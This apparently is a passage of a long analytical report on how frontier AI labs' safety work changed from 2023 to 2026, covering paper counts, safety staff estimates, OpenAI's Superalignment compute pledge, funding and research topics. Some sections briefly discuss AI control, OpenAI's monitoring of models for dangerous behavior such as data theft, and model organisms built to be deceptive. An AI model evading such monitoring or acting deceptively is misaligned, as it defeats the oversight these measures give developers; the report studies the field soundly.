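A gain of that size at the three frontier labs between 2023 and 2025 would have turned 22 safety papers into 30 with no additional effort. That increase of eight is half of the actual rise, from 22 to 38. The real effect could be smaller or larger. Kusumegi and colleagues excluded the core AI fields from this estimate, and they warn that authors who adopt the tools may differ from those who don't. But their data end in June 2024, and the tools have since become much more capable.

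arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026). Submissions to its AI category grew more than sixfold over the same two years (Avasthi, 2026). In response, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month on October 1, 2026. Boboris calls the rule a stopgap and explains that AI has put in doubt the practical limit that used to exist on how fast people could produce papers.

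The cap of two papers a month probably won't change the labs' own counts much. It applies only to the person who submits a paper, so telescoper (2026), a science blogger, expects large groups to get around it by taking turns. The cap allows 24 papers a year, so one employee could have submitted all 20 of Anthropic's safety papers from 2025 if they had been spread evenly. It is more likely to affect comparisons with the rest of the field, where some authors submit far more.

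When papers are easier to write, the publication rate also rises, because the effort of writing is one reason research goes unpublished. Splitting one project into several papers becomes easier too. AI tools can also help with experiments, in which case the extra papers may contain real additional research without additional human effort.

### Which corrections would help

Weighting papers by their number of authors, as Finke suggests, is feasible. One version would count the different employees of a lab who appear on at least one safety paper each year. Splitting a project into three papers or writing faster wouldn't raise this count. However, it would still include people who contributed very little, and a lab could raise it by granting authorship for smaller contributions.

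Counting papers in the same set of venues every year would help account for research that moves between venues, as long as the set includes the alignment blogs. But venues change their rules. In late 2025, arXiv began requiring peer review before accepting review articles and position papers in computer science. According to The Decoder, these papers were never an official category, but moderators had previously accepted them at their discretion. The change did not affect regular research papers, so a careful count would tally them separately.

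Researchers can use hand-checked samples to correct a classifier's count. They would draw random papers from each year, including ones the classifier rejected, and have people label them without seeing the classifier's answers. These labels give the detection and false-alarm rates for each year, and the formula above then gives the true share. In the earlier example, (13.5% − 5%) ÷ (90% − 5%) = 10%. The labelers would still need to agree on what safety research is.

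All of these methods improve the count of published papers, but none can reveal the publication rate. Estimating that rate requires knowing how many safety and capabilities projects a lab completed each year but did not publish, and only the lab has those numbers.

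## How many of the labs' staff work on safety?

None of the three labs publishes this number, and estimates for OpenAI alone run from 15 people to about 200. A reliable head count would be valuable because it doesn't depend on how much research the labs publish. The available evidence suggests that Google DeepMind's safety team grew in 2023 and 2024, while OpenAI lost many of its long-term safety researchers in 2024. At Anthropic, total staff has grown so quickly that the share working on safety has probably fallen. Whether that share rose or fell at OpenAI depends on who counts as safety staff.

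### What the labs disclose

In three editions of its survey, the Future of Life Institute has asked the companies about teams that focus primarily on technical safety research. It asks each company to name these teams, describe their work and give the approximate number of full-time equivalent researchers and engineers on each, counting every person once. It also asks them to separate immediate product safety, such as stopping users from tricking a model into ignoring its rules, from longer-term research such as interpretability. Outsiders have no yearly series of these numbers, and full answers from the three labs would have started one.

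| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Teams, no number | Teams, no number | Teams, no number |
| Anthropic | Did not return the survey | Teams, no number | Teams, no number |
| Google DeepMind | Did not return the survey | No answer listed | No answer listed |
| Meta | Did not return the survey | Did not return the survey | Teams, no number |
| xAI | 3 + 1 | No answer listed | Did not return the survey |
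| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | "Company confidential" | 20 to 30 | 10 or more |

xAI had the smallest team and gave the fullest answer. In summer 2025, it told the Future of Life Institute that three people worked on a mix of long-term research and model improvements, and one on product safety. A year later, the Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI.

OpenAI's answers have become more detailed but still don't include the number of safety staff. In winter 2025, it listed seven subteams and projects under two leaders, one for safety systems and one for alignment. By summer 2026, the list had an eighth entry, "Preparedness". OpenAI had already published the second version of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, so the longer list probably doesn't mean that the lab added a team. Anthropic named its alignment, interpretability, safeguards and "frontier red team" groups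 both times.

Z.ai's two answers, given about seven months apart, cover different teams. The apparent drop of half or more may therefore not reflect any loss of staff. The range of 20 to 30 that Z.ai gave the Institute in winter 2025 covered its evaluation, safety and post-training teams, and post-training includes a lot of ordinary product work. The later answer covered only a "Safety Center".

The big labs' silence about the size of their safety teams is only slight evidence that the teams are small. A lab with an impressive number would have some reason to publish it, but a breakdown of staff by team would also help rivals see where the lab is investing and whom to recruit.

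### Why outside estimates differ so much

The most widely repeated estimate comes from *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026), a Bloomberg column of March 18, 2026. Olson wrote that the people working on AI safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight, and called her count a rough estimate. The detailed figures are available secondhand from Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary on an anonymous website. It says Olson counted about 373 people working full-time on safety among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. It also puts OpenAI at roughly 200 and xAI at two or three. If both figures are part of the 373, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have about 170 between them.

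Mentat says the counting method is undisclosed. It also notes that alignment research, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), trust and safety, and policy are different jobs, and that it is unclear which of them were counted. The 3.4% figure therefore suggests only that safety staff are a few percent of the total under a fairly generous definition.

Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that OpenAI had 15 technical safety researchers, Google DeepMind 30 and Anthropic 40. He made what he called an "intuitive guess" after looking at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work. He included only teams working full-time on advancing technical safety or interpretability, and separately listed ten governance staff at OpenAI and ten at DeepMind.

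The two figures for OpenAI differ by a factor of 13. An invented lab shows how easily the definition alone could produce a gap of that size:

| Who counts as safety staff | People added | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time alignment and interpretability researchers | 15 | 15 |
| Staff who test models for dangerous abilities | 25 | 40 |
| Engineers who build filters and safety training for current products | 70 | 110 |
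| Investigators who find and block abusive users | 50 | 160 |
| Policy and governance staff | 40 | 200 |

Every total in the last column is a defensible count of the lab's safety staff. The same lab could report 15 to a critic who cares about misaligned AI and 200 to a regulator who asks about user protection.

McAleese's figures look low even under the narrow definition, so definition probably isn't the whole explanation. Fifteen people would be fewer than two for each of the eight subteams and projects that OpenAI listed. One reader told him that Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, and another was surprised by how small his numbers were for DeepMind and Anthropic. McAleese agreed that he could be underestimating labs that had grown quickly, and acknowledged that his approach could miss many staff who work on safety only some of the time.

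Neither estimate can show a trend. Olson's covers a single date. McAleese's spreadsheet has one current figure for each organization, and his model applies that figure to every year since the organization's founding, which would give DeepMind 30 safety researchers in 2010. He acknowledged that this made the estimates for the early years too high.

### OpenAI's losses and Google DeepMind's growth

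The best-known evidence of a decline concerns OpenAI in 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had left the company that April, told Fortune that about 30 people there had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence, and that only about 16 remained. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, named ten of those who had left, including chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, cofounder John Schulman, and Jan Leike. Sutskever and Leike had led the Superalignment team, which was meant to find ways of controlling AI far more capable than people. Leike said on leaving that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

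Kokotajlo was a critic who had already left OpenAI, but he had been close to the group and still had friends in it. OpenAI defended its safety record in its reply to Goldman but did not offer a different number. The bigger uncertainty is whether the 16 includes new hires. Kokotajlo seems to have counted how many of the original 30 people had stayed. If OpenAI hired ten safety researchers during the same months, the group would have had 26 members, a fall of 13% rather than 47%.

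His number is close to McAleese's 15 for the following year, which suggests both men had a similar, narrow group in mind. The agreement is weak confirmation, though, since McAleese may well have known of the Fortune story. The Future of Life Institute also thought the loss was real and had lasted. In July 2025, it advised OpenAI to "rebuild lost safety team capacity".

Leike and Schulman both left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024, which reduced OpenAI's safety staff but not the total at the three labs. Counting one company's resignations overstates the loss to the field whenever people leave for similar work elsewhere.

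OpenAI's papers are weak evidence of the size of the decline. The Institute's list has three fewer papers for 2025 than for 2024, which would fit fewer researchers finishing projects after a delay, but a drop that small could also be chance. Kokotajlo described another possible cause to Goldman, a "chilling effect" on people who wanted to publish research about AGI risks, as communications and lobbying staff gained influence over what was appropriate to release. That would lower both the publication rate and the amount of research.

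At Google DeepMind, the available figures point the other way. In an August 2024 post on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical safety research, leaders of its AGI safety and alignment team wrote that the team had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024. Together, those rates mean growth of

1.39 × 1.37 = 1.90

or 90% in about 20 months. They are growth rates without a starting number. If the team had 40 people at the end of that period, it would have had 21 at the beginning. Some of the increase may also have come from transfers after the merger with Google Brain. And since DeepMind has no answer listed in either of the surveys it has returned, the series stops in 2024.

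Even so, Google DeepMind's count of papers on the Institute's list fell in both 2024 and 2025, after the team that does much of this work had begun to grow quickly. Larger teams don't always finish more projects, and new researchers need time to become productive. But the lab was also tightening its publication rules in these years, which could lower the paper count even as the team grew. DeepMind's safety effort probably grew over this period, although its papers alone would suggest that it shrank.

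### What team closures and resignations reveal

OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team after Leike resigned. In February 2026 it also closed its Mission Alignment team, which, according to Future Humanism (citing Platformer), was created to promote the goal of AGI that benefits humanity. Critics often cite the two closures together as proof that OpenAI was cutting safety work.

Closing a team doesn't necessarily end its members' work, though. Kokotajlo said that some of the Superalignment researchers who stayed had moved to other teams where they could pursue similar projects. Mission Alignment had only seven people, and OpenAI reassigned all of them, according to Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026), an anonymous blog post that is harshly critical of the labs. Its leader, Josh Achiam, became the company's "chief futurist". The seven made up about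 0.16% of OpenAI's staff, and they probably didn't belong in a narrow count of safety researchers, since promoting a company's mission isn't technical research.

A new safety team is equally poor evidence of more safety work, because a lab can create one by giving a new name to staff who already do that work.

Closing a safety team can still do harm that doesn't show up in a head count. Researchers who had their own manager and budget may now report to someone who has to ship a product, and their long-term projects then have to compete with the next release. One way to check would be to look at what the former members publish over the next two years. If their papers shift from controlling future systems to making current ones reliable, the closure changed their work even though they all kept their jobs.

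Reported resignations are hard to interpret because hiring usually doesn't make the news. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that several safety researchers had publicly quit leading labs within a week that February. They included Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research and warned that the world was in peril. In October, David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, quit and argued in The Atlantic that AI labs should run like nuclear plants (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*).

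Growing teams also have more people who can leave. If 10% of safety staff resign each year, a team of 30 loses three people and a team of 150 loses fifteen. Public resignations could therefore rise fivefold because the team grew fivefold, even if staff were no less happy. To show that a team shrank, a reader would need to know how many people joined as well as how many left.

Departures still matter, because a cofounder counts the same as a new graduate in a head count, but senior researchers choose which problems a team works on, train the newer members and argue with executives for staff and computing power. Kokotajlo's complaint was partly about this influence. He said people focused on AGI safety were becoming marginalized, and traced the turning point to November 2023, when Altman was fired and rehired and three board members focused on AGI safety lost their seats.

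A rough calculation shows how much a stable head count can hide. Take 30 researchers with an average of four years' experience, or 120 years in total. Fourteen leave, mostly senior people who average six years, and the lab replaces them with fourteen people who have one year each. The total is now

120 − (14 × 6) + (14 × 1) = 50 years

The team still has 30 members but has lost 58% of its combined years of experience. This is a crude measure of ability, and new people may bring better ideas. But the field is so young that few people with six years' experience are available to hire.

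### Safety's share of a much larger staff

Total staff numbers are easier to find than safety staff numbers, and they have grown rapidly. The Information reported that Anthropic grew from 85 to 300 employees during 2023, and OpenAI from 375 to 770. By May 2026, Anthropic had around 3,000, according to an organization chart from The Information. OpenAI had about 4,500 in March 2026.

| Lab | Early 2023 | Late 2023 | Spring 2026 | Growth since early 2023 |
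|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 85 | 300 | 3,000 | 35 times |
| OpenAI | 375 | 770 | 4,500 | 12 times |

Total headcounts are approximate, and sources disagree. In March 2026, Intelligibberish put Anthropic's headcount at about 1,500, half the figure reported two months later. The lower number was probably out of date. The total used changes the percentage working on safety, since 100 safety researchers would be 6.7% of 1,500 employees but 3.3% of 3,000.

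Anthropic's safety staff have probably shrunk as a share of all employees, though their number has very likely risen. The company's workforce grew tenfold between December 2023 and May 2026, so its safety staff would have had to grow tenfold to keep their share. Olson's tally, if Mentat's summary is right, leaves about 170 safety staff for Anthropic and Google DeepMind together. Even if all 170 worked at Anthropic, the share could have held steady only if the company had no more than 17 people on safety at the end of 2023. That is hard to believe of a company of 300 that called itself a safety and research company and had just published seven papers on the Institute's narrow list.

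OpenAI's case is less clear because the estimates use different definitions. Kokotajlo's 30 people were about 3.9% of the 770 employees OpenAI had in late 2023, and the 200 in Olson's count were about 4.4% of 4,500. This slight rise may not be real, because Kokotajlo's figure covers long-term safety researchers and Olson's seems to cover many more kinds of work. McAleese's estimate of 15 people is closer to Kokotajlo's definition. OpenAI's total staff in 2025 was between 770 and 4,500, so 15 people were between 0.3% and 1.9% of it. If McAleese's guess is roughly right, the share of staff working on long-term safety research fell by at least half. If he missed half of OpenAI's safety researchers, the fall could have been anywhere from almost nothing to more than 80%.

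Much of the growth in total staff is outside research. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, examined the labs' open job listings in early March 2026 (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026, *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*). Over the previous year, sales and related roles rose from 17% to 31% of openings at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI, becoming the largest category at both companies. Many of these jobs are technical, such as helping a customer install AI in its business. Research made up 12% of openings at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI.

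Counting safety staff as a share of technical staff would exclude salespeople, but the labs don't publish that share, and Epoch AI's analysis has no separate figure for safety jobs. The technical total would still include engineers who work with customers and do no research.

Comparisons between labs have a related flaw. Google DeepMind employs few salespeople because, as Denain and Hutcheson note, Google's existing sales organization sells Gemini. If Google DeepMind devoted the same proportion of its scientists to safety as OpenAI did, safety staff would therefore make up a larger share of its total workforce than of OpenAI's.

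Job listings describe the positions a company wants to fill rather than the people it has. Denain and Hutcheson warn that one listing may lead to ten hires or none. A small percentage of listings can also be a lot of jobs. OpenAI's 21 openings for chip development were 3% of its listings, which implies about 700 listings in total and about 50 for research. Fifty research openings would still be rapid growth in research for a lab that had around 100 employees in total in 2019.

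In March 2026, OpenAI planned to reach 8,000 employees by the end of the year, according to Intelligibberish. To keep safety staff at 4.4% of the company, about 155 of the 3,500 additional employees would have to work on safety. If hiring followed the mix of job listings, about 245 of the 3,500 would be researchers of any kind. OpenAI could also hire safety engineers and policy staff to hold the share steady, but if it relied on researchers alone, nearly two-thirds of the new researchers would have to work on safety.

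## How much computing power and money have the labs given to safety?

The labs don't publish how much computing power or money they give to safety research. In the best-known commitment, OpenAI promised in July 2023 to devote 20% of the computing power it had at the time to the problem of controlling AI much smarter than people. The team it announced with that promise reportedly got far less before OpenAI closed it ten months later. OpenAI and the nonprofit that controls it have since announced much larger sums, but much of that money is for purposes other than safety research.

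A shortage of computing power, or compute, can limit a safety team as much as a shortage of researchers. If the lab's chips are in use for other work, hiring more researchers won't help much.

### What OpenAI promised

Sutskever and Leike led the new team, Superalignment. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the team aimed to solve the main technical problems of controlling superintelligent AI within four years. OpenAI expected existing methods such as RLHF to stop working because people couldn't reliably judge the answers of a model much smarter than they are.

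The plan needed a lot of compute. The team would first build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then run it on a vast scale to work on the harder problem. The team would train this system partly on tasks that people struggle to judge, using other AI models to help evaluate the work. It would then search the system automatically for bad behavior and for signs of trouble in its internal computations. The team would also deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether its tests caught them.

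OpenAI committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to superintelligence alignment. The 20% is a share of what OpenAI had secured by July 5, 2023, so compute that it acquired later doesn't count. OpenAI didn't say how it would spread the compute over the four years, or make clear who would get it. Near the top of the announcement, just after introducing the new team, OpenAI promised the compute to "this effort", but further down it said it expected many teams to contribute. It described the new team's work as an addition to its existing work on the safety of ChatGPT and on misuse, bias and other harms.

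### What the team received

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported that OpenAI's Superalignment team had never received anything close to 20%. The article appeared in May 2024, days after Sutskever and Leike resigned and OpenAI closed the team. About six anonymous sources who knew the team's work told Kahn that its compute came from the company's regular budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Researchers could request extra "flex" compute for projects that came up between budget meetings, but OpenAI's leaders routinely turned down the team's requests.

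One source said that nobody had explained to the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% each year, 5% each year, or even 1% or 2% for three years and most of the compute in the fourth. The team finished some research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but the same source said that the team's more ambitious ideas stalled for lack of compute.

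Kahn's sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs, their shares in OpenAI or both, so readers can't judge how much each of them knew. Their account is still fairly strong evidence, since Leike wrote under his own name that the team was sometimes "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

The sources disagreed about when the shortage began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Altman and then lost his board seat. Sutskever had been the only team member with enough influence to win arguments over compute. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start. If the five are right, part of the shortage came from an internal power struggle rather than the demands of selling products.

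In April 2026, a New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz (credited in Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness*, 2026) gave a more exact figure. According to Tech Brew's summary, it reported that the team got only around 1% to 2% of OpenAI's compute, on the company's oldest hardware. That would be a tenth or less of what OpenAI had promised, if the promised and reported percentages refer to the same total.

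### Why the wording matters

OpenAI's pledge can be read in at least two ways. Suppose the chips it had secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of work a year. If OpenAI set aside 20% of those chips for the full four years, safety researchers would get 20 units a year, or 80 in total. If it set aside 20% of one year's work and spread that over four years, they would get 5 units a year, or 20 in total.

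Under either reading the yearly amount stays fixed while OpenAI's total compute grows. If the total triples every year,

share of total compute after t years = yearly amount ÷ (100 × 3^t)

| Time since July 2023 | 20 units a year | 5 units a year |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20% | 5% |
| One year | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| Two years | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| Three years | 0.7% | 0.2% |

Over the four years, OpenAI would have a total of 100 + 300 + 900 + 2,700 = 4,000 units of compute. The pledge would be 2% of that on the generous reading and 0.5% on the other.

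Measured by electrical power, OpenAI's compute roughly tripled each year. OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* gives 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* treats as year-end figures. Newer chips do more work with the same electricity, so Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year. At that rate, 5 units a year would fall to 1.3% of the total after one year and 0.3% after two, and even the generous reading would come to less than 1% over the whole period.

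The figures could instead be higher, depending on what "secured" means. By July 2023, OpenAI may have signed contracts for chips it hadn't yet received, which could reasonably count as secured. If those chips would have doubled its capacity, every percentage in the table would double too.

The same uncertainty affects the New Yorker's figure of 1% to 2%. If it is a share of the compute OpenAI had in July 2023, it is less than half of the 5% a year that the weaker reading requires. But it may be a share of what OpenAI had in spring 2024. If compute tripled each year, the total would have been about 2.5 times as large after those ten months, so 1% to 2% of it would equal 2.5% to 5% of the 2023 base, and the top of that range would just meet the weaker reading. If the figure is a share of the number of chips, it overstates what the team could do, because older chips are slower.

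The team almost certainly got much less than most people thought OpenAI had promised. It is harder to show that OpenAI broke the literal promise, because the four years run until July 2027 and it could still supply most of the compute near the end. Waiting also makes the promise easier to keep, since with yearly tripling all 80 units would be only 3% of the compute available in the fourth year. But the team wanted to solve the problem within those four years, so compute that arrived in the last one would have been of little use.

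### How the pledge became broader

On July 22, 2024, five U.S. senators wrote to Altman to ask whether OpenAI still planned to dedicate 20% of "its computing resources" to research on AI safety. They asked what steps it was taking if so, and what percentage it was giving if not. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied at the end of the month that the company continued to uphold the commitment, according to NDTV's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers* (2024). He wrote that OpenAI had always meant the commitment to cover safety efforts across the company, over a "multi-year period". His answer about the pledge didn't include a figure for the compute used so far.

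Critics accused OpenAI of rewriting its promise. Kwon was partly right about the original wording, since OpenAI had expected many teams to contribute. But in 2023 OpenAI promised the compute for superintelligence alignment and described its work on the safety of current models as additional. Under Kwon's version, OpenAI could also count that work, including whatever it would have done without the pledge.

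Kwon kept the fixed base, referring to the resources OpenAI "had secured". Altman, like the senators before him, left it out the next day, when he posted that OpenAI was committed to allocating at least 20% of "the computing resources" to safety efforts across the company. The difference was large by the end of 2025, because a fifth of OpenAI's capacity had grown from 40 megawatts at the end of 2023 to 380.

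### The cost of monitoring

Another 20% figure, unrelated to the pledge, appeared in August 2026, after OpenAI expanded the system that monitors its models for signs of dangerous behavior, such as data theft, while they work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that this monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute (the compute used to run models) of the work it covers, though the increase varies a lot between kinds of work. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, a spokesperson said OpenAI won't pass the cost on to customers, but the company didn't disclose how much of its total compute it monitors.

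Nobody outside OpenAI can work out how much compute the monitoring takes, because they don't know what share of OpenAI's compute the monitored work uses. The monitoring uses another 2% of OpenAI's compute if that share is a tenth, and another 10% if it is half.

OpenAI's spending on monitoring may prevent serious harm, but it is spending on operations rather than research, because most of the compute goes into checking models with existing methods. It also rises automatically as OpenAI does more of the work it monitors, whereas a research budget grows only if somebody decides to increase it. A lab could therefore spend far more on safety each year without giving its safety researchers any more compute.

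The broader version of the pledge would make it easy to confuse monitoring with safety research. If a tenth of OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts of compute at the end of 2025 had gone to monitored work, the monitoring would have used 2 percent of the total, or 38 megawatts. The generous reading of the pledge requires 40 megawatts, so if OpenAI had counted the monitoring as safety, it could have nearly met the pledge without running any alignment experiments.

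### Money promised and money paid

OpenAI and the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls it, have also announced several sums of money. The table lists these sums and the two compute figures.

| Commitment | Amount | Kind | Promised or spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment pledge, 2023 | 20% of compute secured by July 2023 | Research at first, later safety in general | Promised; amount used unknown |
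| Monitoring, 2026 | About 20% on top of the inference compute it covers | Operations | Being spent |
| The Alignment Project, 2026 | $7.5 million | Grants for alignment research | Promised |
| Research on AI and children, 2026 | $2 million | Grants for safety research in the broad sense | Promised |
| Cyberdefense, 2026 | $1 billion | Operations: tools, training and technical aid | Promised |
| Foundation grants, 2025 | $41 million | Grants to more than 200 organizations | Awarded |
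| Foundation program, first year from March 2026 | At least $1 billion | Grants in four areas | $1 billion approved, several hundred million paid |
| Foundation, long term | $25 billion | Disease research and "AI resilience" | Promised |

The smallest sums in the table are the only ones that go entirely to safety research. Business Today reported in *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* (2026) that OpenAI announced a grant on February 19, 2026 to the Alignment Project, a fund that the UK government's AI Security Institute created. The $7.5 million grant was worth about £5.6 million, roughly a fifth of the fund's total of more than £27 million. Individual projects usually receive between £50,000 and £1 million, so the grant would pay for between 5 and about 110 of them. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI argued that labs are best placed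 to do work that needs frontier models and a lot of compute, while outsiders can explore theoretical ideas that don't fit any lab's plans.

Anthropic has also backed the Alignment Project since the fund began in July 2025, but UK AISI lists it as a supporter without giving an amount. There is therefore no Anthropic figure to compare with OpenAI's $7.5 million. Google DeepMind doesn't publish a safety budget either, so the record for all three labs consists almost entirely of OpenAI's announcements.

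In November 2026, OpenAI promised another $2 million to a research network that studies how AI affects children, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety* (2026). This is safety research only in the broad sense. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) reported in September on a $1 billion commitment meant to help the operators of essential services protect themselves, which isn't safety research in either sense. Part of the commitment consists of OpenAI's own AI tools, and if the company values these at the price customers pay, the commitment could cost it well under $1 billion.

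The Foundation's billions are harder to classify. In March 2026, Taylor expected it to invest at least $1 billion over the next year in life sciences, jobs and the economy, AI resilience, and community programs (*Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, 2026). AI resilience initially covers the effects of AI on children, protection against biological threats, and the safety of AI models. Only the model safety part includes much safety research in the narrow sense, and it also funds independent testing and industry standards. Taylor didn't break down the spending. If the Foundation divided $1 billion evenly among the four areas, and then divided the AI resilience share evenly among its three parts, model safety would get about $83 million.

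The larger grants announced so far are for purposes other than safety. The OpenAI Foundation has committed more than $125 million to scientific data for the life sciences (Mahajan and Trefethen, *Public Data for Health*, 2026) and $50 million to 163 community nonprofits (OpenAI Foundation, *Supporting Communities*, 2026). By early December, it had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million (凤凰网, *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构*, 2026). At $1 billion a year, spending the full $25 billion would take 25 years, and Taylor didn't set an end date for it in the update.

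The Foundation's wealth shows how commercialization could pay for safety research. It began 2025 with about $14 million and ended the year with about $167 billion, nearly all of it a stake in the company that sells ChatGPT, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). A nonprofit lab without products would have had nothing comparable to give away. But the Foundation's grants go to outside organizations, so they could expand safety research across the field without expanding OpenAI's own.

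### The call for one-third

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called on major technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research and development budgets to safety. Because the target is a share, the amount required for safety would grow with each budget.

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. At that rate, OpenAI's $7.5 million grant would pay for less than two hours of Anthropic's computing. If half of the $10 billion went to research and development and the rest to serving customers, a third of the research half would be about $1.7 billion for the quarter, more than the OpenAI Foundation planned to spend in a year on all four of its areas. Epoch AI also estimates that Anthropic's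 compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, so compute budgets for safety research would have to grow as fast to keep their share of the total.

No outsider can check whether a lab meets the one-third target. Estimates of labs' total compute are improving. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes a tool that estimates how much compute five leading developers use for research, training and running their models. Share prospectuses may add audited research budgets. But neither source would show how much of the research was about safety.

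Probably none of the three labs is close to a third in the narrow sense. On the generous reading, OpenAI's pledge comes to about 2% of the company's compute over four years, or 4% of its research compute if research uses half of the total. The pledge was a minimum for one problem, so OpenAI's overall effort may be several times larger, but it would have to be about eight times larger to reach a third. Olson's estimate that safety staff make up 3.4% of employees at four AI companies also suggests a low figure, although the share among researchers is probably higher. A lab that counted RLHF, monitoring and security as safety could report a much larger share, perhaps a third, without moving any chips or staff to alignment research.

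## Has the subject matter of the labs' safety research changed?

A lab's safety papers, staff and computing power could all hold steady while its researchers move to different problems. Suppose twenty people stop studying whether a chatbot treats some users unfairly and start training it to give answers that customers prefer. All twenty still work on safety in the broad sense, but much of what they produce now also improves the product.

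By mid-2024, more than half of the three labs' published safety papers were on topics where research also makes AI products more useful, and large AI companies were publishing little about bias. Showing that selling products caused this is harder, because labs concerned about existential risk would have studied many of the same topics anyway.

### What the labs were studying by mid-2024

Delaney and colleagues sorted the three labs' 80 papers from January 2022 to July 2024 into eleven topics by best fit. They also considered whether research on each topic would make a lab's products more useful. The table includes their first version, which had only 61 papers because of the bug in their code.

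| Topic | First version | Corrected | Share | More useful products? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 21 | 31 | 39% | Yes, the largest benefit |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 17 | 19 | 24% | Indirectly |
| Robustness (coping with attacks and unusual inputs) | 8 | 10 | 13% | Yes, in high-stakes work |
| Safety evaluations | 7 | 9 | 11% | Possibly |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | 3 | 4% | No, may limit them |
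| Honest AI | 2 | 3 | 4% | Yes |
| Safety by design (alternatives to today's training methods) | 2 | 2 | 3% | Not soon |
| Unlearning | 0 | 2 | 3% | Only by allowing wider use |
| Model organisms | 1 | 1 | 1% | Little |
| Multi-agent safety (risks when AI systems interact) | 0 | 0 | 0% | Yes, as agents spread |
| Control (limiting the harm a misaligned model could do) | 0 | 0 | 0% | Only by allowing wider use |

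Human feedback, robustness and honesty, which have the clearest product benefits, account for 44 of the 80 papers (55%). Interpretability is the big exception, and Anthropic did most of that work, with 12 of the 17 interpretability papers in the first version.

The correction shows how much one error can change counts this small. Fixing a single bug added 19 papers, ten of them on human feedback, and widened that topic's lead over interpretability from 4 papers to 12. Unlearning went from no papers to two. Delaney and colleagues' own summary page still gave the old total of 61 in September 2025, a year after the correction.

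The labs may have worked on a topic even if the table shows a zero for it. For example, DeepMind has a team for game theory and multi-agent research, and it helped develop Melting Pot, a set of tests of how well AI agents cooperate, but the study's search rules missed this work.

### Why some topics attract labs more than others

Because labs don't publish everything, Delaney and colleagues also asked whether research on each topic would improve a company's reputation, make it easier to comply with regulation, or make its products more useful.

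Research on human feedback does well on all of them, since it makes chatbots both less harmful and more helpful. The topic also includes speculative methods such as debate, in which two AI systems criticize each other's arguments before a human judge. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to favor methods that produce useful results sooner, so research within this topic could shift toward product development without any change in the number of papers.

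Labs have less commercial incentive to study model organisms, which are small models deliberately given a flaw. News that a lab has built a deceptive model could alarm the public, and the results could give lawmakers evidence for new rules. If a product later failed in the way the research had predicted, a court might be more likely to find the company negligent. Researchers also learn little from these models about improving products. Safety researchers who study power-seeking worry about agents that make plans and pursue them persistently, but an agent managing a supply chain needs to do both, so suppressing these tendencies could make it less valuable.

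Labs have an incentive to do research on safety evaluations, but not necessarily to do it well. They gain from tests that convince customers and regulators, but they also gain if the tests are easy to pass. More papers on evaluations could therefore mean that labs are scrutinizing their models more or that they are producing more tests that are easy to pass, and a count of papers by topic doesn't show which.

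Delaney and colleagues left the values of staff and leaders out of this analysis because they thought it was unclear how such values would affect the choice of topics, and because they expected profit to matter more as the stakes grew. The incentives therefore do little to explain why Anthropic wrote so many interpretability papers. They suggested that this might reflect the company's particular history and values.

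### What happened to the neglected topics

Delaney and colleagues predicted that the labs would continue to neglect model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design, though Anthropic might be an exception on model organisms. They expected somewhat more work on control, honesty, unlearning and power-seeking.

Control was an empty research topic, but OpenAI has since put it into practice through the monitoring it expanded in August 2026. Companies have an incentive to do this because monitoring lets them use models they don't fully trust. OpenAI's case also shows that a topic can grow inside a lab even when few papers are published on it.

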